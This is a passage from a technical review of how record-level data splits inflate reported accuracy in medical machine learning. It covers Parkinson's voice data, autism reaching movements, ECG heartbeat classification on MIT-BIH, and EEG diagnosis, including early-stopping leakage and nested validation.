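With the diagnoses shuffled, the record-level model scored 0.954, about the same as its 0.952 with the true diagnoses. If the original score had depended on the disease, it should have fallen to about 0.5, because a model trained on random labels has no disease to learn. This is evidence against Little's account, in which record-level models score well because they have learned the disease in all its forms, and subject-level scores are low because of underfitting. Underfitting can lower a score on new people, but it cannot explain a high score on random labels.

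Some underfitting did occur. As expected from Little's argument, the tapping model detected the disease in new people much more reliably as the number of participants rose. The voice model showed no such improvement, even when trained on data from 120 people.

Voices may still carry some trace of Parkinson's despite this result. When a classifier trained on shuffled labels already scores 0.954, a weak disease signal can raise the score very little. With 240 participants, the score for the true diagnoses began to approach the top of the null distribution but never reached significance. Chaibub Neto and colleagues acknowledge that cleaner audio or better features might have helped.

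The test requires each person to have the same label in every recording, so it does not directly apply to recognizing activities or to a disease whose severity changes between recordings. Chaibub Neto and colleagues thought that restricted shuffles might handle such cases, but left this for later work. The test also assumes that diagnoses are interchangeable between people if the model has not learned the disease. An age difference between patients and controls would break this assumption, so the team matched participants first. A badly tuned model may also miss a real signal.

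### Children reaching for a bottle

The same test has exposed identity confounding outside Parkinson's disease. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) recorded the hand movements of 20 autistic and 20 typically developing children as they reached for a bottle to move it, pour from it or pass it to someone. The groups were similar in age, sex, height and IQ. Each child contributed 40 movements, for a total of 1,600.

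A support vector machine (a method that finds the boundary that best separates two groups) classified every child correctly under a record-level split. Its accuracy was 75% under a subject-level split, still significantly better than chance. The researchers then trained the classifier to identify the child instead of the diagnosis, and it was correct for every child.

When the diagnoses were shuffled, every record-level score was above 50%, and the classifier did not score significantly better on the true diagnoses (p = 0.170). Its score on the true diagnoses was 100%, the maximum, so this p-value implies that it also scored 100% on about 17% of the shuffled labellings.

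Record-level accuracy was already perfect with only four children in the training set. Subject-level accuracy was at chance with four or ten children, 61% with 20 and 75% with 39. We would expect this rise if the model were learning about autism from each additional child, and it suggests that a larger study would achieve higher subject-level accuracy.

Cavallo and colleagues also found that record-level splits can make a model worse, as well as inflate its estimated accuracy. When they chose the model's settings with a record-level split inside the training data, its accuracy on children it had never seen fell to 58%, which was not significantly better than chance. Settings chosen with a subject-level split gave 75% on the same task. The record-level split had apparently favoured settings that were good for recognising individual children.

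### Thousands of speakers, and newer speech models

Identity confounding also affects large groups with few recordings per person. In *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques*, Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi (2021) selected 4,926 mPower voice recordings, exactly two per person, from patients and controls matched by age and gender. A support vector machine scored about 73.5% in record-level cross-validation and 62 to 63% in subject-level cross-validation. Splitting a person's two recordings between the training and test sets therefore inflated accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

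The researchers had set aside a third of the people as a final test. For the support vector machine, the record-level estimate of accuracy was about 20 points too high for these new people, and the subject-level estimate was about 10 points too high. Together these figures imply a true accuracy of around 53%, in groups where guessing would give about 50%. For a random forest, the record-level estimate was off by more than 25 points and the subject-level estimate by about 3. Splitting by subject gave the more accurate estimate for both models, but the estimate for the support vector machine was still far too high.

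Newer neural networks, which are trained on large amounts of speech before any medical data, are even better at recognising speakers. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects depression detection, using interviews with 189 people. They used the same test set of 714 segments from 38 speakers throughout and built two training sets of 5,117 segments each. One contained none of the test speakers, while the other included 714 other segments (14%) from those 38 speakers.

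A fine-tuned version of Wav2Vec 2.0, one of these pretrained networks, scored 58.7% with the first training set and 97.7% with the second. The 58.7% is a weak score, since 70% of all the participants were not depressed. With the second training set, the network's internal features were also enough to identify the speaker 91% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance. A model whose features barely identified speakers gained much less from the overlap and never exceeded about 67%.

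Yeh and colleagues tried to remove speaker information by penalising the network whenever its features revealed who was talking. Speaker identification accuracy fell only to 67%. Accuracy in detecting Parkinson's stayed at 94.8% on known speakers and rose only to 62.4% on new ones.

### How much of the Oxford voice result survives

Datta and Miranda Soberanis analysed both public Parkinson's datasets. Their main model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful features, often to zero. The drop in AUROC from 0.892 to 0.780 given earlier comes from their headline comparison, whose two arms also differed in test-set size and in how the model weighted patients and controls. In a stricter comparison, they changed only whether the folds kept each person's recordings together, and repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times for each kind of split.

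| Voice data, elastic net | Record-level | Subject-level | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, predictions pooled over folds | 0.892 | 0.693 | 0.200 (0.087 to 0.330) |
| AUROC, average of the folds | 0.899 | 0.723 | 0.175 (−0.021 to 0.371) |

The pooled figures are more dependable here. The eight controls are split across five folds, so each subject-level test fold has only one or two healthy people, and its AUROC depends heavily on who they are. The interval for the pooled difference, computed by resampling whole people, is well above zero but wide, so the inflation could be less than 0.1 or more than 0.3.

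Datta and Miranda Soberanis also checked whether the elastic net was too rigid to find the pattern in new people. A random forest, which can fit more complicated patterns, scored 0.829 on the same subject-level folds where the elastic net had scored 0.780, recovering part of the drop from 0.892. Scores varied so much between folds (a standard deviation of 0.12) that this result is weak evidence of how much better a flexible model could do.

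The published voice result seems inflated rather than spurious. About half of the model's apparent skill, measured from the chance level of 0.5, remains when it is tested on people whose recordings were not in its training data. The features behind the result also make medical sense. For example, the elastic net kept pitch period entropy in at least 98% of refits. Little and his co-authors had designed this measure to separate a loss of pitch control from the natural vibrato of a healthy voice.

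The remaining signal is not firmly established, however. With 24 patients and 8 controls, each counted as a single observation, an AUROC of 0.693 has a standard error of about 0.10 by the usual formula, so a 95% interval would just reach 0.5. Some of the signal could also come from group differences other than the disease. *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026), which keeps all of a speaker's recordings in one fold and makes one decision per speaker, warns that a classifier may still partly learn age and sex, since both change the voice.

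In *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech*, Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a public benchmark because differences in data and evaluation had made published results hard to compare. Their benchmark, too, requires different speakers for training and testing.

### Predicting severity

For the telemonitoring data, Datta and Miranda Soberanis predicted each patient's total score on the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale from 16 acoustic features, age and sex. They measured success by R², which is 1 minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean. R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the mean, and negative for a model that does worse.

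The elastic net's pooled R² was 0.106 under a record-level split and −0.065 under a subject-level split, a difference of 0.171 (95% interval 0.138 to 0.225). Its predictions for new patients were off by 9.12 points on average, compared with 8.91 for predicting the mean of the training data. Datta and Miranda Soberanis also ran a random forest, but only on subject-level folds. It did much worse, with an R² of −0.483, so a lack of flexibility does not explain the elastic net's failure. Under a record-level split, the forest would probably have scored far above the elastic net, because it can memorise individual patients more easily.

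Age influenced the elastic net's predictions more than any acoustic feature, moving them by 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.45 for the next most influential feature. Since age differs between patients but hardly changes during a six-month trial, Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the record-level model had largely learned to identify individual patients.

That may be too strong for a linear model, which fits a single slope for age and so cannot store a separate score for each person. But the slope still depends on which 42 people are in the study. If the older ones happen to be more severely ill, a model fitted to some of their recordings will predict their other recordings better than it predicts a new patient's. Rabinowicz and Rosset described this bias in regression methods that do not estimate a separate offset for each person. Datta and Miranda Soberanis leave the exact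 contribution of age to future work.

A subject-level split tests a model on new patients, but a telemonitoring device may not need to work on them. The trial followed patients' progress over time, and a clinic would normally have assessed such patients before sending them home with a device. A random split is still a poor test for this use. The severity scores are linearly interpolated between assessments, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, so a model that recognises the patient can get close to a test recording's score from the scores of recordings made shortly before and after it. A fairer test would train on each patient's earlier recordings, predict the scores of the later ones, and check whether using the voice gives better predictions than the patient's last known score alone.

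## Heartbeat classification from electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A recorder worn for a day captures around 100,000 heartbeats, and someone has to find the abnormal ones. Researchers have been trying to automate this work for about fifty years.

One patient's recording can contain several types of heartbeat, so beat type is a within-subject label, unlike a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease. Random splits still inflate the scores, by a very large amount for some rare types.

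### The MIT-BIH recordings and the EC57 standard

Most of this research uses the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital first distributed in 1980. It contains 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people, with about 110,000 beats in all (Moody and Mark, 2005). Its creators took the recordings from about 4,000 day-long tapes, picking 23 excerpts at random and another 25 because they contained uncommon but clinically important arrhythmias. Two cardiologists independently checked the label of every beat and then settled their disagreements.

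The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) publishes a standard, EC57, for testing programs that detect arrhythmias. Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification*, explain that it sorts 15 types of beat into five classes:

- N, normal beats. This class also takes in escape beats from above the ventricles and beats with bundle branch block, in which the signal reaches one side of the heart late.
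- S or SVEB, supraventricular ectopic beats, which come early and start above the ventricles.
- V or VEB, ventricular ectopic beats, which start in the ventricles.
- F, fusion beats, in which a normal beat and a ventricular beat merge.
- Q, beats that a pacemaker triggered or that nobody could classify.

EC57 recommends several databases, including MIT-BIH, and a set of measures to report for each class, but it has no rule for dividing the recordings between training and testing. An older standard, EC38, defined the first five minutes of each recording as the learning period and the rest as the test period, according to PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database Directory*. That split suits a system that adapts to its patient, such as the one in *A patient adapting heartbeat classifier using ECG morphology and heart-beat interval features* (de Chazal and Reilly, 2006), but it cannot show how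 well a program performs on new people.

### The inter-patient split

De Chazal, O'Dwyer and Reilly (2004), in *Automatic classification of heartbeats using ECG morphology and heartbeat interval features*, divided the database by recording instead. They left out recordings 102, 104, 107 and 217, as EC57 advises, because these contain paced beats, whose shape and rhythm depend on the pacemaker. They put the other 44 into two sets of 22, which researchers now call DS1 and DS2:

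| Recording numbers | In DS1 (training) | In DS2 (testing) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 109 | 101, 106, 108, 109 | 100, 103, 105 |
| 111 to 119 | 112, 114, 115, 116, 118, 119 | 111, 113, 117 |
| 121 to 124 | 122, 124 | 121, 123 |
| 200 to 209 | 201, 203, 205, 207, 208, 209 | 200, 202 |
| 210 to 219 | 215 | 210, 212, 213, 214, 219 |
| 220 to 234 | 220, 223, 230 | 221, 222, 228, 231, 232, 233, 234 |

Silva and colleagues report that the division began with odd and even numbers, after which de Chazal and colleagues swapped some recordings to balance the classes. Their counts are:

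| Class of beat | Beats in DS1 | Beats in DS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45,866 | 44,259 |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 944 | 1,837 |
| Ventricular ectopic | 3,788 | 3,221 |
| Fusion | 415 | 388 |
| Paced or unclassifiable | 8 | 7 |
| All classes | 51,021 | 49,712 |

The balance is good except for supraventricular beats, of which the test set has nearly twice as many as the training set.

De Chazal and colleagues used DS1 to choose among 12 versions of a statistical classifier and kept DS2 for a single test of the chosen version. It detected 75.9% of the supraventricular beats and 77.7% of the ventricular ones. It also mislabelled 4.7% of the roughly 47,900 beats that were not supraventricular, which produced some 2,250 false supraventricular detections against 1,390 correct ones. Only 38.5% of its supraventricular labels were correct.

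The split gave later researchers a common test on new patients, and it gave the field the terms "inter-patient" and "intra-patient".

The standard split nevertheless puts one patient in both the training and test sets. PhysioNet, the public archive that hosts the database, states that recordings 201 and 202 came from the same man, so the split's 44 recordings come from 43 people. Recording 201 is in DS1 and 202 is in DS2. Moody and Mark advise researchers to keep the two together, and Silva and colleagues also point out the overlap, but the original lists remain in use. For example, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) train on 201 and test on 202 in *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers*.

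The effect on the overall score is probably small, since recording 202 is one of 22 test recordings. Dropping it from DS2 is a simple repair that leaves the training set unchanged, so a researcher can score the same model with and without the shared patient and still compare it with older results.

### One network under both splits

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepArrhythmia*, measured how much the split affects the results of a convolutional network that other researchers designed in 2017. The network found 90.0% of the supraventricular beats with a random split of beats, but only 9.7% with the DS1/DS2 split. The share of fusion beats it found fell from 87.5% to 0.5%, which is about two of the 388 in DS2.

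Physiology may explain why performance drops for supraventricular and fusion beats. A supraventricular beat usually spreads through the ventricles by the normal route, so its main wave looks much like that of the patient's normal beats. It differs mostly in its timing and in the small wave before the main one. A fusion beat blends a normal and a ventricular beat, so its shape depends on what both look like in that patient. A feature that identifies an abnormal beat in one person may therefore be of little use in another.

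A random split gives the classifier training beats from the same person to compare with each test beat. The 44 recordings contain about 2,290 beats each, so in a random 70/30 split the training set has about 1,600 beats from the same recording as any test beat. If the test beat is abnormal, some of these will be abnormal beats of the same kind, recorded within the same half hour. The rare beats are also likely to be concentrated in a few people, because the makers chose 25 of the recordings for their uncommon arrhythmias. If so, the training set will usually contain near-copies of a rare test beat.

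Recognising the patient's beats may explain only part of the gap. A random split also lets the network train on beats from all 44 recordings instead of 22, and a 70/30 split would provide about 1,950 supraventricular beats for training, compared with 944 in DS1. Li and colleagues did not separate the two effects, but a hospital using the network on new patients would get the low recall either way.

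The much simpler classifier of 2004 found three-quarters of the supraventricular beats in the same test set. Its inputs included the intervals between beats, and timing may carry over between patients better than shape does. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this in their own system, which combines a language model with tools that measure the ECG. When they removed the tool that measures intervals, amplitudes and shape, the macro-F1 fell from 0.593 to 0.353. The comparison with the 2004 classifier is loose, however, because a classifier can always find more abnormal beats by producing more false alarms, and the 2004 classifier produced a great many.

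Newer models also make many errors on new patients. Li and colleagues' system had a higher macro-F1 on DS2 than the existing models they compared it with, but it misclassified 64% of the supraventricular beats and 91% of the fusion beats as normal. They report a 95% interval of 0.583 to 0.603 for its macro-F1. The test set has only 22 people, so an interval that narrow probably comes from resampling beats as if they were independent. It would be wider if it accounted for differences between patients.

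### Why accuracy barely moves

A reader who looked only at overall accuracy could miss a collapse of this size. Accuracy weights each class by how common it is, while balanced accuracy gives every class the same weight:

accuracy = Σ p_k·r_k

balanced accuracy = (1/K) Σ r_k

where p_k is the share of beats in class k, r_k is the recall for that class and K is the number of classes. In DS2 normal beats make up 89.0% of the total, supraventricular beats 3.7% and fusion beats 0.8%. Applying the two sets of recall figures to the DS2 counts gives:

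| Class | Beats in DS2 | Recall, random split | Recall, DS1/DS2 | Extra beats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supraventricular | 1,837 | 90.0% | 9.7% | 1,475 |
| Fusion | 388 | 87.5% | 0.5% | 338 |

The network would miss 1,813 more abnormal beats. These make up 3.6% of the test set, so accuracy would fall by only 3.6 percentage points if nothing else changed.

A program that labeled every beat normal would be 89.0% accurate on DS2 but would detect no arrhythmias. *TransECG-SSL* (2026) includes the same calculation for its own patient-level split of MIT-BIH, where labeling every beat normal gives an accuracy of 85.2% but a balanced accuracy of 0.200, which is chance for five classes.

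Accuracy can rank a program that calls every beat normal above a useful one. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* gives the 2004 classifier's overall accuracy as 83%, six points below the score for calling every beat normal. The convolutional network that Li and colleagues tested on DS2 had a micro-F1 of 0.839, also below that baseline of 0.890. (Micro-F1 pools all the beats and equals accuracy when each beat gets exactly one label.) The network's macro-F1 was 0.423, against about 0.24 for calling everything normal, so it had learned something. Mommen and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.41%, which is only about five points above the baseline.

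Silva and colleagues list results from studies that tested the same model with both splits. One convolutional network had an accuracy of 99.48% with patients mixed across the training and test sets and 88.34% with patients separated, so its error rate was about 22 times as high on new patients. Its positive predictive value, the share of its detections that were correct, fell from 98.83% to 48.25%. The accuracy of another network, designed for low-power devices, fell from 98.26% to 92.07%, making its error rate between four and five times as high.

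### How many studies separate patients

Silva and colleagues reviewed 122 journal articles published from 2017 to 2024. They chose 100 by citations, with some places reserved for recent work, and added 22 about running models on low-power hardware. In total, 96 articles (79%) used MIT-BIH and 68 (56%) followed the AAMI recommendations, but only 37 (30%) kept training and test patients separate. The articles that did not separate them were, on the whole, more influential in the citation network.

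The sample favours famous papers, so it does not give a rate for the whole field. Not all of the other 85 studies mixed patients between training and test data. One of them trained a network on 91,232 recordings from a private collection and tested it on 328 recordings that Silva and colleagues describe as independent. In their tables, Silva and colleagues also mark two studies as inter-patient but list accuracies (98.0% and 98.26%) that come from a random split, as their own text makes clear. A reader looking for the best result on new patients could easily pick one of these.

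Another highly cited study tested its method on the de Chazal recordings but included beats from the test patients in its training data. It compared its scores with those of de Chazal and colleagues, whose program was not trained on any beats from the test patients, so the comparison is poor evidence of which method is better.

Random splits have remained in use since the review. *ECG-LDC* (2026) divides the MIT-BIH data at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. *HAT‐ECG* reports an accuracy of 99.91% under a random split of beats. It acknowledges that the same person's beats can appear in both the training and test sets, and it adds a test that separates patients. It keeps the random split so that its results can be compared with those of earlier studies that used one. This reason is understandable for any one team, but it means that each study with an inflated score gives later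 studies a reason to use the same kind of split. Teams that want to separate patients sometimes cannot be sure they have done so, because some ECG collections lack patient identifiers. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) had to work around this problem.

### Hospital recordings on a large scale

Even a correct patient-level split of MIT-BIH tests a model on people from the same hospital, recorded with the same equipment in the 1970s. In *Beyond MIT-BIH* (2026), Nicolson, Lunelli and colleagues took xECG, a large network pretrained on ECGs, and trained it further on MIT-BIH and on INCART, a collection of 75 recordings from St Petersburg, keeping patients separate. They then tested it on MIMIC-IV-ECG, a hospital dataset of 706,073 recordings.

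On MIT-BIH, a version of the model had an F1 score of 0.973 for ventricular beats. On the hospital data, its F1 score was 0.726, with a sensitivity of 0.826 and a positive predictive value of 0.648, meaning about 35% of its detections were wrong. On a third dataset, of 6,871 recordings, the sensitivity was 0.930, but half of the detections were wrong. The MIT-BIH score is for classifying single beats, whereas in the third dataset, and apparently in the hospital data, the task was to detect whether a whole recording contained a ventricular ectopic beat. The fall from 0.973 to 0.726 therefore does not isolate the effect of changing hospitals.

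The false alarms had recognisable causes. In the hospital data, 52.5% of them occurred in recordings with conduction defects and 25.8% in recordings with atrial fibrillation. In the third dataset, right bundle branch block was among the main causes. Bundle branch block widens the main wave of the heartbeat, which is also the typical sign of a ventricular beat. EC57 counts beats with bundle branch block as normal, so a model has to learn to tell them from ventricular beats using whichever patients with the condition are in its training data. MIT-BIH has only 47 people.

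Some of the loss in positive predictive value may simply reflect a difference in how common abnormal beats are. MIT-BIH contains a deliberately high share of unusual arrhythmias. If abnormal beats are less common in another dataset, a larger share of the detections will be false, even if the model classifies each kind of beat equally well in both datasets.

Nicolson and colleagues also found a fault that a benchmark of pre-segmented beats would not reveal. Their model reads the signal in fixed-length windows, so it can count a beat twice if the beat straddles two windows. Merging neighbouring predictions of the same class helped at ordinary heart rates, but at very fast rates it also merged separate beats. Above 120 beats per minute, the correlation between predicted and true beat counts was −0.420. Training the model to locate each beat as well as classify it raised the correlation to 0.776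 but did not reduce false alarms.

Li and colleagues found a similar loss when they trained and tested models on different datasets, using four in all. Their own system had a micro-F1 of 0.952 on new patients from MIT-BIH, but only 0.554 when trained on MIT-BIH and tested on INCART. A support vector machine's apparent robustness may only reflect how common normal beats are. It scored about 0.88 on MIT-BIH whichever of the other three datasets it was trained on, which is about what it would get by labeling nearly every beat normal. Li and colleagues attribute such scores to the model defaulting to the most common class.

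## Diagnosis from brain recordings (EEG)

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, often 19. It is cheap and non-invasive. Researchers have tried to use it to diagnose dementia, Parkinson's disease, depression, schizophrenia and attention disorders, and to detect epileptic seizures.

Few EEG datasets have more than about a hundred people, which is not many for training a neural network. Researchers therefore cut each recording into segments of a few seconds and treat each segment as a separate example. A five-minute recording at rest gives 150 two-second segments. Some studies also treat each electrode's signal as a separate example, although the electrodes pick up much of the same activity.

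### A signature in the background

Researchers often describe an EEG by its power spectrum, which shows how strong the signal is at each frequency f. A common model of the spectrum is

log₁₀ P(f) = b − χ·log₁₀ f + peaks

The peaks are brain rhythms, which change with what a person is doing. The rest is a smooth background that weakens as frequency rises, with height b and slope χ. The height and slope differ between people and stay fairly stable from one session to the next. Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Demuru and Fraschini in which features of the background identified people more accurately than the strength of the rhythms did, with eyes open or closed.

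Neural networks retain this signature even when they aren't trained to identify people. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to the internal features of three large networks pretrained on EEG (LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE) to identify the person. In a dementia dataset of 65 people, the classifier was right for 91 to 99% of the five-second segments, compared with 1.5% by guessing. Each person in that dataset had only one recording, so quirks of the recording session may have helped the classifier tell people apart. In three datasets where people had several recordings, accuracy ranged from 59 to 99.5%.

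When Lin and colleagues removed the background from the signal, identification accuracy with LaBraM and CBraMod fell by 9 to 19 percentage points. Removing the rhythms made almost no difference. REVE's features still identified nearly everyone without the background, so the background is not the only source of identity information.

On a chronic stress dataset of 17 people, one team reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90 with the same people in the training and test data. That was the best of four random splits, and the worst gave 0.67. When Lin and colleagues tested on people who were not in the training data, all three pretrained networks scored between 0.43 and 0.50, where chance is 0.50.

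### Alzheimer's disease and seizures under both splits

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured the inflation by running two published networks under both kinds of split. They did not change or tune either network because they wanted to compare the splits rather than find the best model.

For their first experiment, Brookshire and colleagues used recordings from a memory clinic in California. Specialists there had diagnosed 49 patients with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, without using the EEG. The comparison group was 49 patients who complained of memory problems but had no impairment the specialists could confirm. Both groups had 18 men and 31 women. The researchers cut five minutes of EEG, recorded at rest with open eyes, into two-second segments and used them to train a convolutional network that another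 team had designed for Parkinson's disease.

For their second experiment, Brookshire and colleagues used a public dataset from Siena, Italy, with 47 seizures from 14 people with epilepsy. The network classified 1.5-second segments as seizure or seizure-free. The researchers took as much seizure-free recording from each patient as there was seizure recording.

| Task | Record-level accuracy (95% interval) | Subject-level accuracy (95% interval) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
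|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 99.8% (99.1 to 100.0) | 53.0% (43.1 to 64.8) | 94% |
| Seizures | 79.1% (78.8 to 79.4) | 65.1% (61.3 to 69.1) | 48% |

In the Alzheimer's experiment, the network was nearly perfect with a record-level split but no better than guessing on new people. In ten-fold cross-validation with a record-level split, each test segment has about 134 other segments from the same person in the training set. The network came close to its final score after only about 15 passes through the data.

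The patients with dementia were also ten years older on average than the comparison group (73.9 against 63.9). A network could have beaten chance by detecting signs of age instead of the disease, but this one did not beat chance on new people.

EEG may still contain signs of Alzheimer's disease despite the 53% result, which came from one untuned network. The comparison patients also had memory complaints, which may have made the groups harder to tell apart. On the dementia dataset that Lin and colleagues used, with 36 Alzheimer's patients and 29 healthy people, pretrained networks reached balanced accuracies of 0.75 to 0.81 under a subject-level split.

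### Why seizure detection loses less

Seizure labels vary between segments from the same patient, unlike a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Half of each patient's segments came from seizures, so recognising the patient did not by itself help the network predict the label, and it had to learn something about seizures under either split.

Brookshire and colleagues suggest two reasons why a record-level split still helped. One is that seizures may look different in different patients, so a network does better when it has trained on the same patient's seizures. The other is that segments from a single seizure resemble each other. The 47 seizures lasted about a minute each (47 minutes and 21 seconds in total), which makes roughly 40 segments per seizure. A random split puts most of a seizure's segments in the training set. Holding out whole seizures while leaving the patient's other seizures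 in the training data would separate the two effects, but they did not try this.

Recognising a recording helps a model much more when seizures are rare and the data have not been balanced. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026), which introduces a large pretrained network, calculates how well a hypothetical detector that ignores the signal would score on CHB-MIT, a public dataset with 980 hours of EEG from 23 children. For each 30-second segment, the detector is told only whether the full recording, usually about an hour long, contains a seizure anywhere. It reaches an AUROC of 0.905.

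The figure follows from how the seizures cluster. The detector gives every seizure segment the high score. A seizure-free segment gets the same score, and so ties, only if its recording also contains a seizure. If q is the share of seizure-free segments for which this is true, then

AUROC = 1 − q/2

and an AUROC of 0.905 implies that q is about 0.19. Seizures occupy 0.456% of all segments, so of the segments that the detector flags, only about 2.4% contain a seizure. A random split of segments would let a network learn which recordings contain seizures and approach the same AUROC with no idea of what a seizure looks like. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many detections are correct, exposes the trick. It is just 0.024 for the imaginary detector, compared with 0.39 to 0.47 for the three versions of the NeurDuo network on new patients.

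Like the heartbeat data, CHB-MIT includes one person twice. Its 24 folders come from only 23 children, because one child returned for a second recording a year and a half later. NeurDuo split the data by folder, so this child was in both the training and test data in two of the five folds. Removing the child's test segments changed the area under the precision-recall curve by at most 0.018 for any model, and did not always lower it.

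### Sixty-three published studies

Brookshire and colleagues also surveyed 63 papers that used deep networks to identify neurological or psychiatric conditions from EEG. Only 17 (27%) clearly kept all of each person's segments on the same side of the split. According to their table, 39 used record-level splits, three used both kinds of split in different analyses, and four were unclear.

The count of 39 probably overstates bad practice somewhat. Brookshire and colleagues classified a paper as record-level if it described cutting recordings into segments and did not mention keeping subjects together, so they would have counted a team that kept subjects together without saying so. They also included studies that trained a separate model for each patient. Such a model is meant for use on that same patient, although Brookshire and colleagues doubt that clinics could often supply the labelled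 recordings it needs. Fifteen of the 39 are seizure studies, where accuracy is probably inflated less than in studies of diagnosis. Still, 15 of the 29 studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, Alzheimer's disease and depression, which mostly assign one label per person, used record-level splits.

Eight of the paper's ten authors worked for SPARK Neuro, which develops diagnostic aids for neurodegenerative disease and funded the research. The company could benefit from evidence that other groups' published accuracies are too high. However, Brookshire and colleagues published the code for both networks, anyone can download the seizure data, and a university team with no declared financial interest has since found the same pattern in other datasets.

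### Four networks and three tasks

That team, based mainly in Padua, ran a much larger comparison. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, trained more than 100,000 models. They used four network designs: ShallowConvNet, EEGNet, DeepConvNet and T-ResNet, listed here from the simplest to the most complex by their ranking. Each network had three tasks:

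- Parkinson's disease: tell 40 patients who had stopped their medication for at least 12 hours from 41 healthy people of similar age.
- Dementia: tell apart 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy people.
- Movement: decide whether a person was moving the left fist, moving the right fist, or imagining one of these two movements. There were 106 healthy people, and everyone did all four.

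They compared five validation schemes. One was ten-fold cross-validation with a record-level split. Two used subject-level splits, with either ten folds or one person per fold. The last two were nested versions of these, which used data from separate people to decide when to stop training.

With the record-level split, the three simpler networks had nearly perfect scores on both disease tasks. Under the ten-fold subject-level split, ShallowConvNet had the highest F1 scores on both diseases, but they were far below its record-level scores. Its results on the three tasks were:

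| Task | Chance | Record-level F1 | Subject-level F1 | Subject-level balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 50% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 85.4% |
| Dementia, three classes | 33% | 1.00 | 0.59 | 58.1% |
| Movement, four classes | 25% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 54.7% |

These are medians over the ten folds. In the disease tasks, the best and worst folds often differed by more than 30 percentage points.

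The movement task had the smallest inflation, about 0.10, and its record-level score was never close to perfect. As in the seizure data, each person contributed data from every class.

More complex networks had little or no advantage on new people. DeepConvNet did slightly better than ShallowConvNet on movement, with an F1 score of 0.56, but on Parkinson's disease its F1 score fell from 1.00 to 0.52, with a balanced accuracy of 53.3%. The low accuracy was partly due to chance. When Del Pup and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the grouping of people into folds, DeepConvNet scored between 62 and 74%, still below ShallowConvNet.

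### Test subjects who decide when training stops

A subject-level split can leak in another way. Neural networks train in repeated passes through the data, called epochs. If training goes on too long, a network starts to memorise its training examples and gets worse on new people. Developers therefore test it on some held-out people during training and keep the version that did best on them, a method called early stopping.

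Many EEG studies then report the score on those same people. No version of the model was trained on their recordings, but the developer chose the one that scored highest on them.

Suppose a network has learned nothing about a disease, and its prediction for one held-out patient flips at random between right and wrong as training continues. With four independent stopping points, the chance that at least one gives the right prediction is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. Real epochs are not independent, so the upward bias is smaller. It is also smaller with a larger group of held-out people, because a version of the network that classifies one of them correctly may misclassify others.

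Nesting removes this leak by using different people to decide when to stop training and to test the network. Del Pup and colleagues set aside the test subjects, then split the remaining people into a training group and a group that decided when to stop. They repeated this with every possible stopping group and used the same test groups as the ordinary scheme, so the two sets of scores are directly comparable. Nesting requires many training runs. Holding out one person for testing and another for stopping takes N(N − 1) runs for N people, or 25,266 per network across the three tasks.

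The nested scores were lower for nearly everyone in the disease tasks. When Del Pup and colleagues tested on one person at a time, at most 2 of the 81 people in the Parkinson's data and 9 of the 88 in the dementia data had a higher median score under nesting, whichever network they used. The table gives median balanced accuracies, with the nested values calculated from the percentage changes they report.

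| Network | Parkinson's, ordinary | Parkinson's, nested | Dementia, ordinary | Dementia, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet | 99.4% | 88.4% | 88.2% | 63.0% |
| EEGNet | 97.8% | 76.7% | 94.4% | 59.9% |
| DeepConvNet | 100.0% | 81.7% | 90.6% | 52.4% |
| T-ResNet | 91.4% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 45.1% |

Nesting also changed the ranking of the networks. ShallowConvNet came first on both diseases, replacing DeepConvNet on Parkinson's disease and EEGNet on dementia, so a developer who relied on the scores obtained without nesting would have picked the wrong network. (Del Pup and colleagues name DeepConvNet as the original leader on both diseases, but their figures for dementia favour EEGNet.)

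Del Pup and colleagues conclude that early stopping on the test subjects favours larger networks, which have more freedom to fit them. The results only partly support this. EEGNet is compact, with about 2,100 adjustable weights in the dementia task, yet it lost more accuracy than ShallowConvNet on both diseases.

The ordinary scores in this table look surprisingly high next to the 85.4% and 58.1% that ShallowConvNet achieved with ten folds, partly because stopping was tailored to a single person and partly because the scores are medians. All of a person's segments have the same diagnosis, so each person's score is the share of their segments that the network got right, and a median over people doesn't show how low the worst scores are. For ShallowConvNet on dementia, a quarter of the people scored below 49% even without nesting.

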